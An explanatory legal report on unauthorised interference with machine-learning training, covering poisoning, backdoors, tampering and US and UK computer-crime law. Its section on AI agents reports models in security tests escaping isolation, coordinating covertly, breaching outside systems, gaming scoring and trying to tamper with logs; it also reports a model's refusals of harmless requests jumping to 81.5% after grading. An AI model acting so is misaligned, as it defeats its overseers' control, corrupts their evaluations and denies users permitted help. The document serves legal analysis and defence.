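# Unauthorised interference with machine-learning training: what the law forbids and how it can be enforced

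## Where a training run can be interfered with

Interference with machine-learning training is any deliberate act that changes, corrupts, delays or stops the process by which a computer model learns from data. Someone can do this by planting false examples in the data, altering code or saved files, or disrupting the machines. The result may be a model that performs badly, a model with hidden behaviour its developer never intended, or a large bill for wasted computing. Whether an act breaks the law depends mainly on which part of the process the person interfered with and what permission they had.

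A model consists mostly of a long list of numbers called weights. A language model uses them to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, in a text. During a training run, software compares each prediction with the actual next token, measures the error, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce it. After trillions of tokens, the weights determine what the model can do and how it behaves. No one writes this behaviour by hand or can reliably work it out by inspecting the weights.

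### From web page to finished model

Apertus is a family of language models from the Swiss universities ETH Zurich and EPFL and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre (CSCS). It is a good example because its developers publish their data and code as well as the weights, and are unusually frank about what went wrong. *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) describes how the team further trained two existing models, with 8 billion and 70 billion weights, on roughly 4 trillion and 2 trillion tokens of text, images and sound, respectively.

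The team begins by collecting data. It uses only datasets that anyone can download, and it keeps a public list of their versions and licences. Many image datasets contain only web addresses, and the team's software downloads whatever it finds there, so the people who run those websites control the content. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) classification of attacks, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), notes that an attacker may be able to buy some of the listed domains and replace their content. That would be data poisoning, which means adding chosen examples to the training data, or altering existing ones, to change what the model learns. A partial remedy is the hash, a short fingerprint of a file that changes if the file changes. If a dataset's publisher issues hashes, anyone who downloads the files can reject those that differ,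 but this won't catch poison that was already in a file when the publisher computed its hash.

Software then discards most of the raw text. For its multilingual web text, the Apertus team kept the 10% of documents in each language that scored highest on an automatic quality classifier. The developer or the supplier of the filtered dataset controls this step. An outsider can influence it only by writing pages that are likely to score well, but someone with access to the classifier could remove a subject or a point of view from the data without adding anything false. This is tampering, which means using access to code, settings, stored data, weights or machines to change them, whether the access came from a break-in or from an employer.

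Labelling comes next. A label is the answer the developer wants the model to learn for a given input, and for a chatbot the labels are the replies in example conversations. Some developers pay people to write or rank them. The Apertus team assembled about 3.7 million text conversations, many from published collections, and used other organisations' models to write much of the new material. Text written this way can carry traits of the model that produced it. In one collection, Xu and colleagues found replies that still contained the name of EuroLLM, an earlier European model, and had to generate replacements. Interference at this stage means wrong or slanted answers, which could come from a contractor, a dataset's publisher or a model that somebody else trained. Only about 16,000 of the 3.7 million conversations teach the model to refuse dangerous requests, so a saboteur who wanted to weaken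 that behaviour would have fairly few records to alter, although later stages of training also shape it.

The main computation runs on 256 machines for the smaller Apertus model and 512 for the larger, with four processors in each. The Apertus team writes the training code and chooses the settings, while CSCS operates the Alps supercomputer, schedules the jobs and upgrades the system software. Unrelated scientific projects use the same machine. Suppliers were also involved in the first Apertus campaign. The computer maker HPE corrected part of the network software, and staff of HPE and the chip maker NVIDIA co-wrote an account of the campaign, *An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps* (2026). Someone could interfere by changing one number in a settings file, tampering with a software library, or repeatedly killing a job. Vassilev and colleagues cite research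 on a "Dropout Attack", in which an adversary lowers the model's accuracy on chosen categories by manipulating only the random numbers that training uses.

Long runs stop and restart often. The second stage of the larger model took 463 hours, spread over 65 jobs. To resume, a job loads a checkpoint, which is a saved copy of the weights and the training state. A full checkpoint of the 70-billion-weight model is about 1.2 terabytes, so the team keeps full copies only at the boundaries between phases and keeps only the weights, about 132 gigabytes, from the others. The developer owns these files, but the computing centre manages the storage they sit on. If someone deletes a checkpoint, the team loses the work done since the last usable one. Altering a checkpoint is harder to notice, because the next job loads the changed weights and continues training from them.

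The remaining stages are fine-tuning, a shorter period of training on the example conversations, and then training against a grade. In one grading stage, reinforcement learning, the Apertus model attempted tasks from a pool of about 349,000 prompts, and software scored the results by comparing mathematical answers with a key and running computer programs against tests. In another, a separate model, Qwen3.6-27B, scored several replies to each prompt, and the training code pushed Apertus towards the best and away from the worst. The developer normally controls the answer keys, the tests and the scoring model's instructions. Anyone who can edit them can steer the model without changing its training data.

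The grading stages are short but can greatly change a model's behaviour. On a test meant to measure refusals of harmless requests, the smaller Apertus model refused 3.6% after fine-tuning and 81.5% after the grading stages. Most of the increase came from the stage with the judge model, which took under twelve hours. Some of the test's requests deserve a refusal, but the increase is still far larger than anyone would want as a side effect, and it happened without any interference.

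### Who is in a position to interfere

The most distant attacker has no access to the developer's systems and interferes only by publishing material. Hershkovitz (2026), in *Data Poisoning Primer*, a study for Israel's Institute for National Security Studies, argues that this is often easier than a conventional cyber operation, since it may be enough to leave corrupted material where future systems will probably collect it. Hershkovitz says that states, criminals, business competitors and people with few resources could all do it. One case in the study is the Pravda network, a Russian-linked operation that places manipulated content in open sources, including editions of Wikipedia, from which developers may later gather training text.

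A supplier has more influence and usually a contract or a licence. Suppliers provide data, software libraries and ready-made models, which the developer runs or trains on without inspecting every part. Vassilev and colleagues cite research in which a hidden behaviour in a supplied model survived the buyer's fine-tuning, and even additional safety training.

An intruder has no permission and gets in with a stolen password or a software flaw. On a shared supercomputer, the intruder may get in through another project's account. An insider, meaning an employee, intern or contractor, starts with legitimate and often broad access. The *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) says that any researcher at the developer can copy and adapt a training run, and that a person from outside the core team ran the first stages of post-training for one model. The company also tracks the full lineage of every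 run. Where access is that wide, a dispute will usually be about whether the insider's permission covered the particular act, rather than whether the insider could enter the system, as in the case of the intern whom ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese owner, took to court.

An AI agent is software, built on a model, that takes actions towards a goal somebody has set. An agent that a developer lets write training code or manage jobs has access much like an insider's. An insider may tell it to sabotage a run, or an outsider may hijack it by planting instructions in a document it reads, which Vassilev and colleagues treat as a general weakness of agents. The agent may also change a test or a settings file because that is a quick way to reach its goal, though no human wants the result. The model being trained can act too. During reinforcement learning, Apertus produced programs that the grading system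 executed. Xu and colleagues ran these programs in a sandbox, a closed-off environment on separate machines, which isolates them from the training system.

### What the interference is for

An attacker can pursue quite different aims from the same position, and NIST has names for most of them in its classification. NIST uses "poisoning attack" as the broad term for attacks in which an adversary interferes with a model during training. Two kinds are data poisoning, in which the adversary controls part of the training data, and model poisoning, in which the adversary controls the model itself.

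NIST uses the term "availability poisoning" for attacks that make a model worse across the board. Ordinary performance tests usually expose these attacks because the whole model is affected. Around 2016, spammers attempted something similar when they sent millions of emails to confuse the classifier behind Gmail's spam filter.

Poisoning that changes a model's answers on one subject is harder to notice than poisoning that makes the model worse overall. NIST defines a targeted poisoning attack as one that changes the model's predictions on a small number of chosen inputs, and Vassilev and colleagues describe a wider version that affects a group of similar inputs. A model poisoned in this way could give wrong answers about one company or one medicine and score normally on everything else.

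A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only when a particular input, the trigger, is present. In the first published example, from 2017, researchers added a small patch to some training images and changed their labels. The classifier learned to give the false label to any image with the patch. In a chatbot, the trigger may be a word or phrase that switches off its refusals. Researchers have found that 250 documents can be enough to plant a backdoor in a language model, according to ITPro's *The hidden cost of data poisoning in machine learning*.

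Some interference is meant only to waste time and computing power. The Apertus 1.5 pretraining runs used about 2 million processor-hours. Xu and colleagues estimate that the larger model's real progress was about 30% slower than its measured speed because of start-up time, saving and loading checkpoints, and stalls before failures. A saboteur could hide a little extra delay among these ordinary ones.

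### Where NIST's categories and legal ones part

NIST wrote its classification for engineers. It is voluntary, and Vassilev and colleagues state that it sets no legal standard. A drafter who borrows its terms should know where they differ from legal ones.

The classification's largest gap is that it leaves out permission. It sorts attackers by what they can control, such as training data, source code or the model's weights. Computer-crime law usually depends on authorisation, meaning permission for the act in question from whoever controls the system or data. "Training data control" covers both a burglar who rewrites a stored dataset and a blogger who writes a misleading page. Vassilev and colleagues list the corruption of Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from its conversations, as a real poisoning attack. Users corrupted Tay in less than a day in 2016, but they did so by talking to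 it, as Microsoft had invited them to do.

The word "availability" also means different things in machine-learning security and in law. NIST classes an attack that makes a model's answers generally poor as an attack on availability. Computer-crime law defines damage as impairment of the integrity or availability of data or systems, so poisoning a model may not count as damage if the machines work normally and every file is exactly as the developer saved it. Conversely, swapping one stored training file for another impairs the integrity of data even if the finished model turns out the same.

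NIST's taxonomy covers attacks that exploit the statistical nature of machine learning and leaves ordinary cyberattacks to other classifications. Deleting checkpoints or killing jobs therefore has no obvious place in it, although these are the forms of interference that look most like familiar computer crime. The taxonomy includes attacks that waste energy and time, but those consist of queries to a finished model.

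The document's terms are not entirely consistent. One glossary entry describes model poisoning as modifying the training process itself, which would include changing the code. Another defines it more narrowly, as involving control over the model's parameters. A statute that adopted the term by reference would inherit that ambiguity. Every attack in the NIST scheme also involves an adversary, so the scheme does not cover an agent that rewrites its own grading test without any human directing it.

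### What falls outside

Copying a model is a different wrong from interfering with its training, because a thief who downloads a checkpoint or reconstructs the model by sending it many queries leaves the training run unchanged. NIST calls reconstruction through queries "model extraction" and classifies it as a privacy attack. One incident can involve both copying and interference, because knowing the weights helps an attacker design more effective poisoning attacks.

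Manipulating a model through its prompts after training also leaves the weights unchanged, though it is sometimes misleadingly called "poisoning". ITPro reports that Microsoft uses "AI recommendation poisoning" for hidden instructions that companies put behind "summarise with AI" buttons so that a user's assistant will favour their brand. Microsoft found 50 such prompts from 31 companies in 60 days. The prompts alter the assistant's memory without training the model. Hershkovitz also uses "data poisoning" to cover tampering with the reference sources that a finished model consults, a broader meaning than most bans on interference with training would need. The distinction is less clear when a system keeps learning from its users, as Tay did, because each prompt may then become training data.

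Deliberate data poisoning can also be authorised, because the people who control a training run may choose what goes into it. *Apertus* (2025), the first Apertus report, lists synthetic material for research on data poisoning among the additional pretraining data.

Honest error causes the most trouble in practice, because its traces can look just like sabotage. Xu and colleagues discarded their first attempt at the opening stage for the smaller model. Its learning rate, which sets how far the weights move at each step, was twice what it should have been, and the English web, mathematics and code portions of the text were missing. The datasets were scattered across personal directories with no master list, so the launch scripts found only some of them. The correct run took 44 hours on 256 machines, about 45,000 processor-hours. Elsewhere in the project, the cluster's automatic clean-up deleted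 parts of the prepared data, and a faulty script dropped an entire dataset because of one flagged sample. A mismatch in settings between two late stages damaged the larger model's mathematics, and the team traced the cause only after release. If an engineer with a grudge had caused any of these faults deliberately, it would have been interference, but the missing files and loss of performance would have been much the same.

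## Testing an act against United States computer-crime law

The main United States federal law against computer crime is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (18 U.S.C. § 1030). Congress passed the first version in 1984 and substantially changed it in 1986. None of its offences mentions machine learning, so a prosecutor charging someone under it for interfering with a training run has to use provisions that Congress aimed at break-ins, viruses and deleted files. As of 11 November 2026, the U.S. Code's *Fraud and related activity in connection with computers* lists no amendment since October 2020.

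Four of the Act's offences are relevant to training, one for getting into a computer and three for damaging one. The table follows the official text in *Title 18* of the U.S. Code. The longer prison terms for damage depend on whether the conduct caused one of six harms, such as a loss of at least $5,000.

| Offence | What the person must do | State of mind about damage | Does it reach insiders? | Longest prison term, first offence |
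|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access, (a)(2) | Enter a computer, or a closed part of one, and obtain information | Irrelevant, since the offence needs no damage | Only if they enter an area closed to them | 1 year, or 5 if done for gain, to further another crime or civil wrong, or for information worth over $5,000 |
| Intentional damage, (a)(5)(A) | Transmit a program, information, code or command | Must intend the damage | Yes | 1 year, or 10 with a listed harm |
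| Reckless damage, (a)(5)(B) | Enter a computer without authorisation | Must be reckless | No | 1 year, or 5 with a listed harm |
| Damage and loss, (a)(5)(C) | Enter a computer without authorisation | None needed | No | 1 year |

### Which computers count

Nearly every computer that trains a model is a "protected computer", a term that covers any machine "used in or affecting interstate or foreign commerce or communication". In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court majority read the access offence as covering at least all information on all computers that connect to the internet. The definition also includes machines abroad whose use affects American commerce, so an attack on a Swiss supercomputer could qualify if an American company were renting time on it. Storage that works together with a computer counts as part of it, so the definition covers a saved checkpoint as well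 as the processors. Coverage is less certain for a cluster that its owner keeps off the internet, though a machine that trains a product for sale across state lines would seem to affect commerce.

### Open and closed gates

The access offence applies to a person who "intentionally accesses a computer without authorization or exceeds authorized access" and obtains information by doing so. *Cybercrime and the Law*, a primer for the US Congress (Berris, 2023), explains that courts count merely reading data on a screen as obtaining information. *Van Buren* largely settled the dispute over what it means to exceed authorised access.

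Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, used his valid login to look up a licence plate in a police database. A man secretly working with the FBI had offered him about $5,000 for the search. Van Buren knew his department allowed searches only for police work. A jury convicted him, and the judge sentenced him to 18 months in prison.

The Supreme Court reversed the conviction by six votes to three. Justice Barrett, writing for the majority, called the test a "gates-up-or-down inquiry". A person either can or cannot enter a computer system, or a particular area within it such as a file, folder or database. Opening a folder without permission is an access offence, but opening a permitted folder for a bad reason is not. Under the government's reading, an employee could lawfully take a file in the morning to prepare for a meeting and commit a crime by taking the same file in the afternoon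 to help draft a résumé to send to a competitor. Barrett wrote that, under this reading, any employee who read the news on a work computer against company rules would be a criminal.

The Act's history supported the majority. The 1984 version covered people who used their access "for purposes to which such authorization does not extend", and Congress removed those words in 1986. A new rule against insiders who misuse legitimate access would therefore restore coverage that federal law had for two years.

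Courts have not fully settled what counts as a gate. In a footnote, the majority declined to decide whether limits in contracts and policies can count as well as technical barriers. A Lawfare commentary welcomed the decision for settling that the Act is fundamentally a trespass statute, but regretted the footnote. Lower courts have since differed. Berris describes a 2022 appeals decision, *hiQ Labs v. LinkedIn*, which held that a public website has no gates, so a company that collected data from one after receiving a letter telling it to stop had not acted without authorisation. A trial court in Utah thought a jury could find against someone who reached unprotected but obviously sensitive pages by guessing their addresses.

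The access offence therefore fits insiders who interfere with training badly. An engineer whose account can edit the training code has authorised access to it, whatever they intend to do there. The offence would apply if the engineer opened a repository or storage area closed to them, but there are fewer such areas when a developer lets its researchers copy and change runs freely. The offence also requires obtaining information, which an insider may not need to do to sabotage a run.

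### What counts as damage

The Act defines damage as any "impairment to the integrity or availability of data, a program, a system, or information". Deleting a checkpoint makes data unavailable and rewriting a stored training file impairs its integrity, so these obvious kinds of tampering fit this definition. Courts disagree about whether the impairment has to do any harm. In *United States of America v. Michael Thomas* (2017), the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, noted that the definition does not mention harm but that some trial courts still look for a negative effect on the system. It left the question open.

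The prosecution of a Mr Zeng shows how broadly the word "damage" might be read. The FBI arrested Zeng, who had worked for the games company Machine Zone, in August 2015 on suspicion of stealing its trade secrets for use in China. According to the law firm Foley & Lardner's account, *Press Delete, Go Directly to Jail?* (2018), prosecutors later dropped most of the case and kept a single charge of intentional damage, because Zeng had erased his company laptop before returning it. They argued that intentionally deleting any information is damage, even if the deletion is not permanent and the information has no value to the employer. Zeng replied that the Act required a transmission from outside, and that the government had to prove the company could not get the information from another source. Judge James Donato asked the government's lawyer whether it made her queasy that an employee could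 commit a federal felony by erasing files in a "dyspeptic moment". On 5 December 2017 he found Zeng not guilty and gave no reasons.

An acquittal without reasons does not bind later courts, so both arguments remain available. On the government's reading, an outsider's edit to a single worthless record in a stored dataset would count as damage. Zeng's argument about other sources would matter just as much, because a developer may hold several copies of a dataset and a saboteur could argue that deleting one impaired nothing.

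It is harder to say whether a model is itself damaged when its backdoor came from poison that altered no stored file, such as user feedback. One New York trial court, cited by the Fifth Circuit, found damage where a system no longer works as it did when the owner first had it and has "an unwanted characteristic". A backdoor is unwanted, but this model has never worked without it. A prosecutor might do better to argue that the whole training system was impaired, because it no longer produces what its owner set it up to produce. Berris describes damage more loosely, as a hacker making a computer behave contrary to its owner's intentions, which fits a backdoor well. No court appears to have applied either description to a model's weights.

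### Permission to do the damage

The intentional-damage offence covers anyone who "knowingly causes the transmission of a program, information, code, or command" and, as a result, "intentionally causes damage without authorization". A person can commit it without breaking in. Courts have read "transmission" to include delivery by compact disc as well as over the internet, and some regard the exact means as irrelevant.

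Michael Thomas's case tested the law's wording on authorisation. He managed information technology at ClickMotive, a software and web-hosting company, and had full access to its network. After the company fired a friend of his, he spent a weekend deleting 625 backup files, disabling future backups and diverting executives' emails to an account he had created. He entered false contact details so that colleagues would not receive automatic alerts. He also changed a setting so that remote access would be cut off the next time somebody rebooted a system, then left a resignation letter. ClickMotive spent over $130,000 repairing the damage.

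Thomas argued that his job included deleting files and taking systems offline, so no damage he caused as an employee could be unauthorised. The Fifth Circuit disagreed. In this offence the words "without authorization" apply to the damage, not the access, so the question was whether Thomas had permission for "that particular act of damage". The judges used the system's "expected norms of intended use" to determine the limits of a general permission. ClickMotive had no specific policy on deleting backups, and prosecutors never put its employee handbook in evidence, but in the court's view no reasonable employee could have thought such acts were permitted. Thomas had also used a colleague's credentials to enter the office, told the FBI that he wanted to make his successor's job harder, and fled to Brazil before his indictment. The trial judge sentenced him to the four months he had already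 spent in custody, three years of supervision and $131,391.21 in restitution.

The Supreme Court decided *Van Buren* four years later, but that case concerned the phrase "exceeds authorized access", which the intentional-damage offence does not contain. The Court also described damage under the Act as technological harm, such as the corruption of files. The Fifth Circuit's reasoning therefore probably survives. Its weakest part is the reference to expected norms, which comes from an older case about access. A judge who prefers a clear line between permitted and forbidden access might now be reluctant to rely on those norms.

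The other two damage offences can cover an intruder who never meant to break anything, but they apply only to people who access a computer without authorisation, which courts generally take to mean outsiders. Congress intended this limit, and a 1996 Senate report quoted by the Fifth Circuit explained that insiders would face criminal liability only if they meant to cause damage. An engineer who doubles the learning rate by mistake, or whose faulty script deletes a dataset, therefore commits no offence under the Act, however expensive the result.

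### Loss and punishment

The Act defines loss as "any reasonable cost to any victim". That covers responding to the incident, assessing the damage, restoring data and systems to their earlier condition, and revenue lost or costs incurred because of an interruption of service. Berris reports that federal courts disagree about whether there must be an interruption at all, which affects how much of a wasted training run a victim can count. The threshold is only $5,000 in losses over one year, and a few days of investigation by senior engineers could reach that even without counting the computing time.

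Prosecutors may not need to count money. The other listed harms are:

- interference with somebody's medical care;
- physical injury;
- a threat to public health or safety;
- damage to a computer that the US government uses for justice, defence or national security;
- damage to ten or more protected computers within a year.

If a saboteur kills a job that runs on hundreds of machines, as the Apertus runs did, the last item arguably makes the offence a felony without any calculation of losses. It is more doubtful that a subtly altered settings file "damages" every machine that reads it, since the machines keep working properly.

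For intentional damage, the maximum sentence rises to 20 years after an earlier conviction under the Act, and to life if the offender knowingly or recklessly causes a death. Those limits could matter for a poisoned medical model. Attempts and conspiracies are also crimes. Courts judge an attempt by the harm it would have caused if completed, so a poisoner can still be punished if the developer catches the poison before training starts. Threatening to corrupt a run unless the developer pays is a separate offence, with a maximum sentence of five years. Victims can also sue within two years of the act or of discovering the damage, if one of the listed harms other than the ten-computer harm occurred. The Act does not allow civil claims for negligent design of software.

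### Early attempts to apply the Act to poisoning

*Legal Risks of Adversarial Machine Learning Research* (Siva Kumar, Penney and colleagues, 2020) is the most systematic attempt to match attacks on machine learning with the Act, but it predates *Van Buren*. Its main purpose is to warn researchers, since the Act exempts law-enforcement and intelligence work but not security testing. *Law and Adversarial Machine Learning*, a 2018 paper that Siva Kumar co-wrote, also considered poisoning but did not examine how courts differed in applying the Act. By 2020, four federal appeals courts treated misuse of permitted access as a possible crime and three did not.

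Siva Kumar and colleagues imagined a paid image-recognition service that retrains on its users' feedback. An ordinary customer with no direct access to the training data poisons it through that feedback. The customer is not guilty on the narrow view of the access offence, because they bypass no technical barrier, but they might be on the broad view, because the terms of service forbid interfering with the system. Siva Kumar and colleagues conclude that on either view the customer has probably committed intentional damage, since the queries are commands and the poisoned system has lost its integrity.

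The paper also correctly predicted that the Supreme Court would choose the narrow view. It argued that this would improve security by pushing companies to build real defences instead of relying on contract terms that serious attackers ignore. Since the Court's June 2021 decision, a breach of terms of service is unlikely to be an access offence, subject to the footnote about contracts and policies. The paper's conclusion on damage did not depend on that dispute and still stands as an argument.

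This argument is thin, though. Siva Kumar and colleagues give it only a few sentences and never ask whether the service had authorised the effect. Their example is Tay, the Microsoft chatbot whose users corrupted it by talking to it, and a defendant could say that ugly conversation is within the expected norms of a public chatbot. A prosecutor would answer that no company invites a coordinated effort to ruin its product. The offence also requires an intention to cause damage, and the defendant may have wanted only to provoke a funny reply. The paper is also inconsistent about integrity. It finds no damage when a customer tricks a model into a wrong answer, but it finds damage when a customer tricks a model into a task its owner never intended, although neither trick changes the model.

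Kilovaty (2024), in *When Manipulating AI Is a Crime*, takes a wider view of access. He argues that a chatbot's content restrictions are a technical gate, so a user who evades them with a cleverly written prompt gains access without authorisation, much like an attacker who slips database commands into a web form. If he is right, a user who defeats a filter to poison the training data might also commit the access offence. But Kilovaty was writing about extracting forbidden output from a finished model, and the offence requires the person to obtain information. He also concedes that a content filter may be more of a speed bump than a real barrier, a distinction he takes from the law professor Orin Kerr.

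### An intruder alters a dataset

The law applies most easily when someone steals a password, logs in to a developer's storage and changes the labels on a few thousand training examples. The storage is part of a protected computer, the intruder has entered it without authorisation, and looking through its directories is enough to obtain information. Sending commands to rewrite the labels is a transmission, and the damage is intentional because the intruder meant to change the data. If the intruder claims to have altered them by accident, the lesser damage offences could still apply.

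A scientist whose valid account on a shared supercomputer is for an unrelated project might find a way into the developer's folders. The access offence would apply, because the scientist had permission to use the computer but entered a closed part of it. Prosecutors could not fall back on the two lesser damage offences, which cover only people who access a computer "without authorization" and not those who exceed their authorized access. To prove a damage offence, they would have to show that the scientist intended the damage.

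### An employee changes training code they may edit

The access offence and both lesser damage offences fail here. That leaves intentional damage, which depends on whether the person had permission to cause the damage and intended to cause it. An employee who deletes every checkpoint on the night before resigning is in much the same position as Thomas. The Fifth Circuit said it would rarely make sense for an employer to authorise harm to its own system.

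Most sabotage of training would be less obvious than what Thomas did. Every day, researchers change learning rates, drop datasets and rewrite loss calculations as part of their job, and many of these experiments make the model worse. ClickMotive's staff could testify that nothing Thomas did looked like normal maintenance or a novice's mistake, but a developer may be unable to say that about one altered number in a settings file. The most important evidence is therefore evidence of concealment, such as a false description of the change, the use of somebody else's login or a search for ways to avoid logging.

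A change that the employee believes is an improvement is harder still to judge. Suppose an engineer who thinks the model refuses too many requests quietly removes half the examples that teach it to refuse. The file is no longer what the company approved, which looks like impaired integrity. The engineer will say that adjusting the data was part of the job and that the model scores better as a result. Under the Fifth Circuit's test, the question is still whether the company permitted this particular act, and a written rule that only certain people may change that dataset would make the answer much clearer. State law may cover the act even if federal law does not. All fifty states have computer-misuse statutes, and Kerr has suggested that an employee who deletes an employer's files may also be guilty under general property-crime laws.

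### A contributor slips a change into a shared package

Developers build their training code on software packages that volunteers and companies maintain in public. A trusted contributor could add a few lines that corrupt the random numbers a package supplies. If the maintainers accept the change, a developer could then download the update and train with it. The contributor never logs in to the developer's machines, and the developer chooses to install the package.

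The intentional-damage offence fits harmful code in a shared software package reasonably well. Berris lists malicious software updates and embedded malicious code as likely forms of transmission, and cites a 2002 appeals decision, *United States v. Sullivan*, in which code inserted into one computer system eventually reached hand-held computers. The developer agreed to run the package but not to the damage, and the offence depends on whether the damage was authorised. A popular package would also reach the ten-computer threshold quickly. Intent would be the hardest element to prove, because a harmful line in shared software usually looks like an ordinary bug, and the law bars victims from suing over negligent design.

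Siva Kumar and colleagues reach nearly the opposite result. In their chart, an attack on the supply chain of machine-learning models counts as the access offence on either view, but only possibly as the intentional-damage offence. They had in mind an attacker who breaks into a repository or intercepts a download, and they make the damage offence depend on whether the attacker bypassed a technical barrier. After the Fifth Circuit's decision, that condition looks unnecessary. Damage is the stronger charge against an invited contributor, who bypasses no barrier and may not commit the access offence unless the added code also sends information back or opens a way in.

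### An AI agent acts without instruction

A real example of this case occurred in July 2026. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company's models bypassed the controls that isolated them from the internet during internal cybersecurity tests. They compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards for the tests, and it described their actions as misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks.

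Two staff members of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and a colleague from Redwood Research spent a combined six days investigating at OpenAI. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report that agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another used an unsanctioned message board to coordinate the attack. About 1,200 agents used the board and about 700 joined the attack, and their main motive seems to have been to learn how the test was scored. Greenblatt (2026), in a shorter piece under the same title, adds that the agents found a universal way to cheat on the test within four hours, then spent days trying to trick the scoring system into accepting the results, including by trying to tamper with logs. OpenAI also said, in a passage that the writer Zvi Mowshowitz quoted in November, that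 on 19 July five agents ran commands on its research computers, changed evaluation settings and retrieved private grading code. These agents interfered with a test rather than with training, but an agent that can alter evaluation settings may well be able to alter training settings too.

Prosecutors cannot charge the agent. The Act's definition of a person lists individuals, companies, government bodies and any "legal or other entity", and no American law treats a model as an entity that can commit a crime. They would need to charge a human or a company with the required state of mind. If somebody told the agent to sabotage a run, that person's intention is enough, and the agent is only the means. If nobody did, and the agent altered only its own developer's machines, the Act hardly applies, because the developer is both the victim and the only possible defendant. That changes if the machines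 belong to a cloud provider or a university, or if the agent moves on to somebody else's systems, as OpenAI's agent did.

*AI Gone Rogue*, a law firm's alert (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026), argues that a company in OpenAI's position could be liable for reckless damage because it knowingly ran highly capable models, set them to exploit software flaws, turned safeguards off and left one link to the outside. The alert cites two cases. In *United States v. Morris* (1991), the court upheld the conviction of a man whose self-copying program spread through university, government and military computers without further direction from him. In *Bowen v. Porsche* (2021), a judge let a claim proceed against a carmaker whose remote software update caused damage the company had not intended.

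The difficulty is that the access must be intentional, although recklessness is enough for the damage. Morris wrote a program to get into other people's computers, and Porsche meant to send its update to the cars, but by OpenAI's account nobody there meant the models to enter Hugging Face. A prosecutor could argue that a company that orders its models to break into systems intends the break-ins that follow, or could attribute the models' own purposes to the company that ran them. Either argument would be new. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that no court has decided how to measure intent when an AI system causes the intrusion.

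Their theory is weaker still for a second set of incidents, which Anthropic disclosed that July. Its models had gained unauthorised access to the production systems of three organisations during security tests, after a misconfiguration left some test environments connected to the internet. Two of the organisations had not noticed the access. A company that believes it has cut the connection is not consciously disregarding the risk of an escape, though it may be careless. Cohen and colleagues advise companies to record a risk assessment before they reduce any safeguard. Such a record could help to show that a company acted responsibly, but it could also prove that the company knew of the risk, a requirement for recklessness.

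An executive order of 2 June 2026 told the Attorney General to prioritise cases against people who use AI to access or damage computers illegally. It did not change the elements of the offences. California took a different approach when it sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, alleging, according to the Los Angeles Times, that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. That argument depends on what OpenAI should have anticipated, and does not require anyone there to have intended a break-in. No court has yet ruled on it.

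### What prosecutors have charged

As of early December 2026, there appears to be no public record of an American prosecution for interfering with a training run. The nearest examples are cases of ordinary sabotage by insiders, such as Thomas's and one Berris mentions, in which a former railway employee deleted files and removed administrator accounts on his employer's network.

The best-known criminal case about AI training systems concerned theft. Federal prosecutors charged Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, with copying confidential files about the chips and software that Google uses to train large models, while he was involved with companies in China. In January 2026 a jury in San Francisco convicted him of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. The copying did not disrupt Google's training systems, and the charges did not depend on damage to any computer.

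Ding's job gave him access to the files, so after *Van Buren* it would have been difficult to charge him with exceeding authorised access. The trade-secret laws avoided that problem because they concern what a person takes and for whom, regardless of whether the person was allowed to access it. If an employee ruins a model without copying anything, those laws do not apply, so prosecutors are left with the intentional-damage offence and must prove what the employer had allowed.

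## Testing an act against British, European and treaty law

The main British offence depends less than the American one on proof of damage and more on the person's state of mind. Under section 3 of the *Computer Misuse Act 1990*, a person is guilty if they do an unauthorised act in relation to a computer, know that it is unauthorised, and either intend it to impair something or are reckless about whether it will. The act does not have to impair anything. Recklessness means, roughly, taking an unreasonable risk that one is aware of.

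### The British offence

The impairment can affect how a computer or program operates, access to a program or data, or the reliability of data. It can be temporary, so an attempt to slow a training run for an afternoon is enough. The person need not have a particular machine or file in mind, which matters if a saboteur plants a line of harmful code in a shared software package without knowing who will install it.

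An act is unauthorised unless the person is responsible for the computer and entitled to decide on the act, or has consent to it from someone who is. Consent must therefore cover the act itself, much as the Fifth Circuit held in Michael Thomas's case, and an engineer with full access to a cluster can still do something there that nobody allowed. The engineer must also know that the act is unauthorised, so someone who honestly believes that removing refusal examples is part of the job commits no offence, even if the employer would have forbidden it.

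The clearest difference from American law concerns reckless insiders. Suppose a researcher breaks an explicit rule by loading an untested patch onto machines that several teams share, knowing that it may corrupt other people's checkpoints. The American offence of reckless damage does not cover the researcher, because it applies only to outsiders. In Britain the same act carries up to ten years in prison. An engineer who types the wrong learning rate into their own settings file still commits no offence, because the employer authorised the edit.

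The British access offence, which carries up to two years in prison, is also wider than the American one. Parliament defined access to include altering or erasing data, and made permission depend on the kind of access. An employee who may read a dataset but not edit it therefore gains unauthorised access by editing it, even if every part of the system they enter is open to them.

A further offence, in force since 2015, covers unauthorised acts that cause, or create a significant risk of, serious damage to human welfare, the environment, an economy or national security. The person must intend that damage or be reckless about it. The maximum sentence is 14 years, or life if the act seriously endangers lives, health or national security. The act need not be the direct or main cause of the damage. This rule suits cases of interference with training, because a developer, a hospital and a doctor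 may all stand between a poisoned medical dataset and an injured patient.

British courts can try a section 3 case if either the person or the computer was in the relevant part of the United Kingdom. They can therefore try somebody in London who corrupts a training run on a Swiss supercomputer, or somebody in Zurich who corrupts one in London. They can also try a British national who acted abroad, provided the act was a crime there too.

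### Whether a run on bad data has been "impaired"

When a training run uses corrupted data, the processors may still run at full speed and the training program may still work as its programmers intended. It is then hard to say that anyone has impaired the operation of a computer or of the training program.

The reliability of data is a better ground. If an intruder changes the labels in a stored dataset, the developer can no longer depend on them, and that is enough whether or not the model is affected. English judges have interpreted "reliability" broadly. In *Zezev* (2002), the High Court considered a request to extradite two men accused of planting a message in the financial company Bloomberg's system under somebody else's name. It held that a record showing the wrong sender affects the reliability of the data. Similar reasoning seems to apply to a record showing the wrong label.

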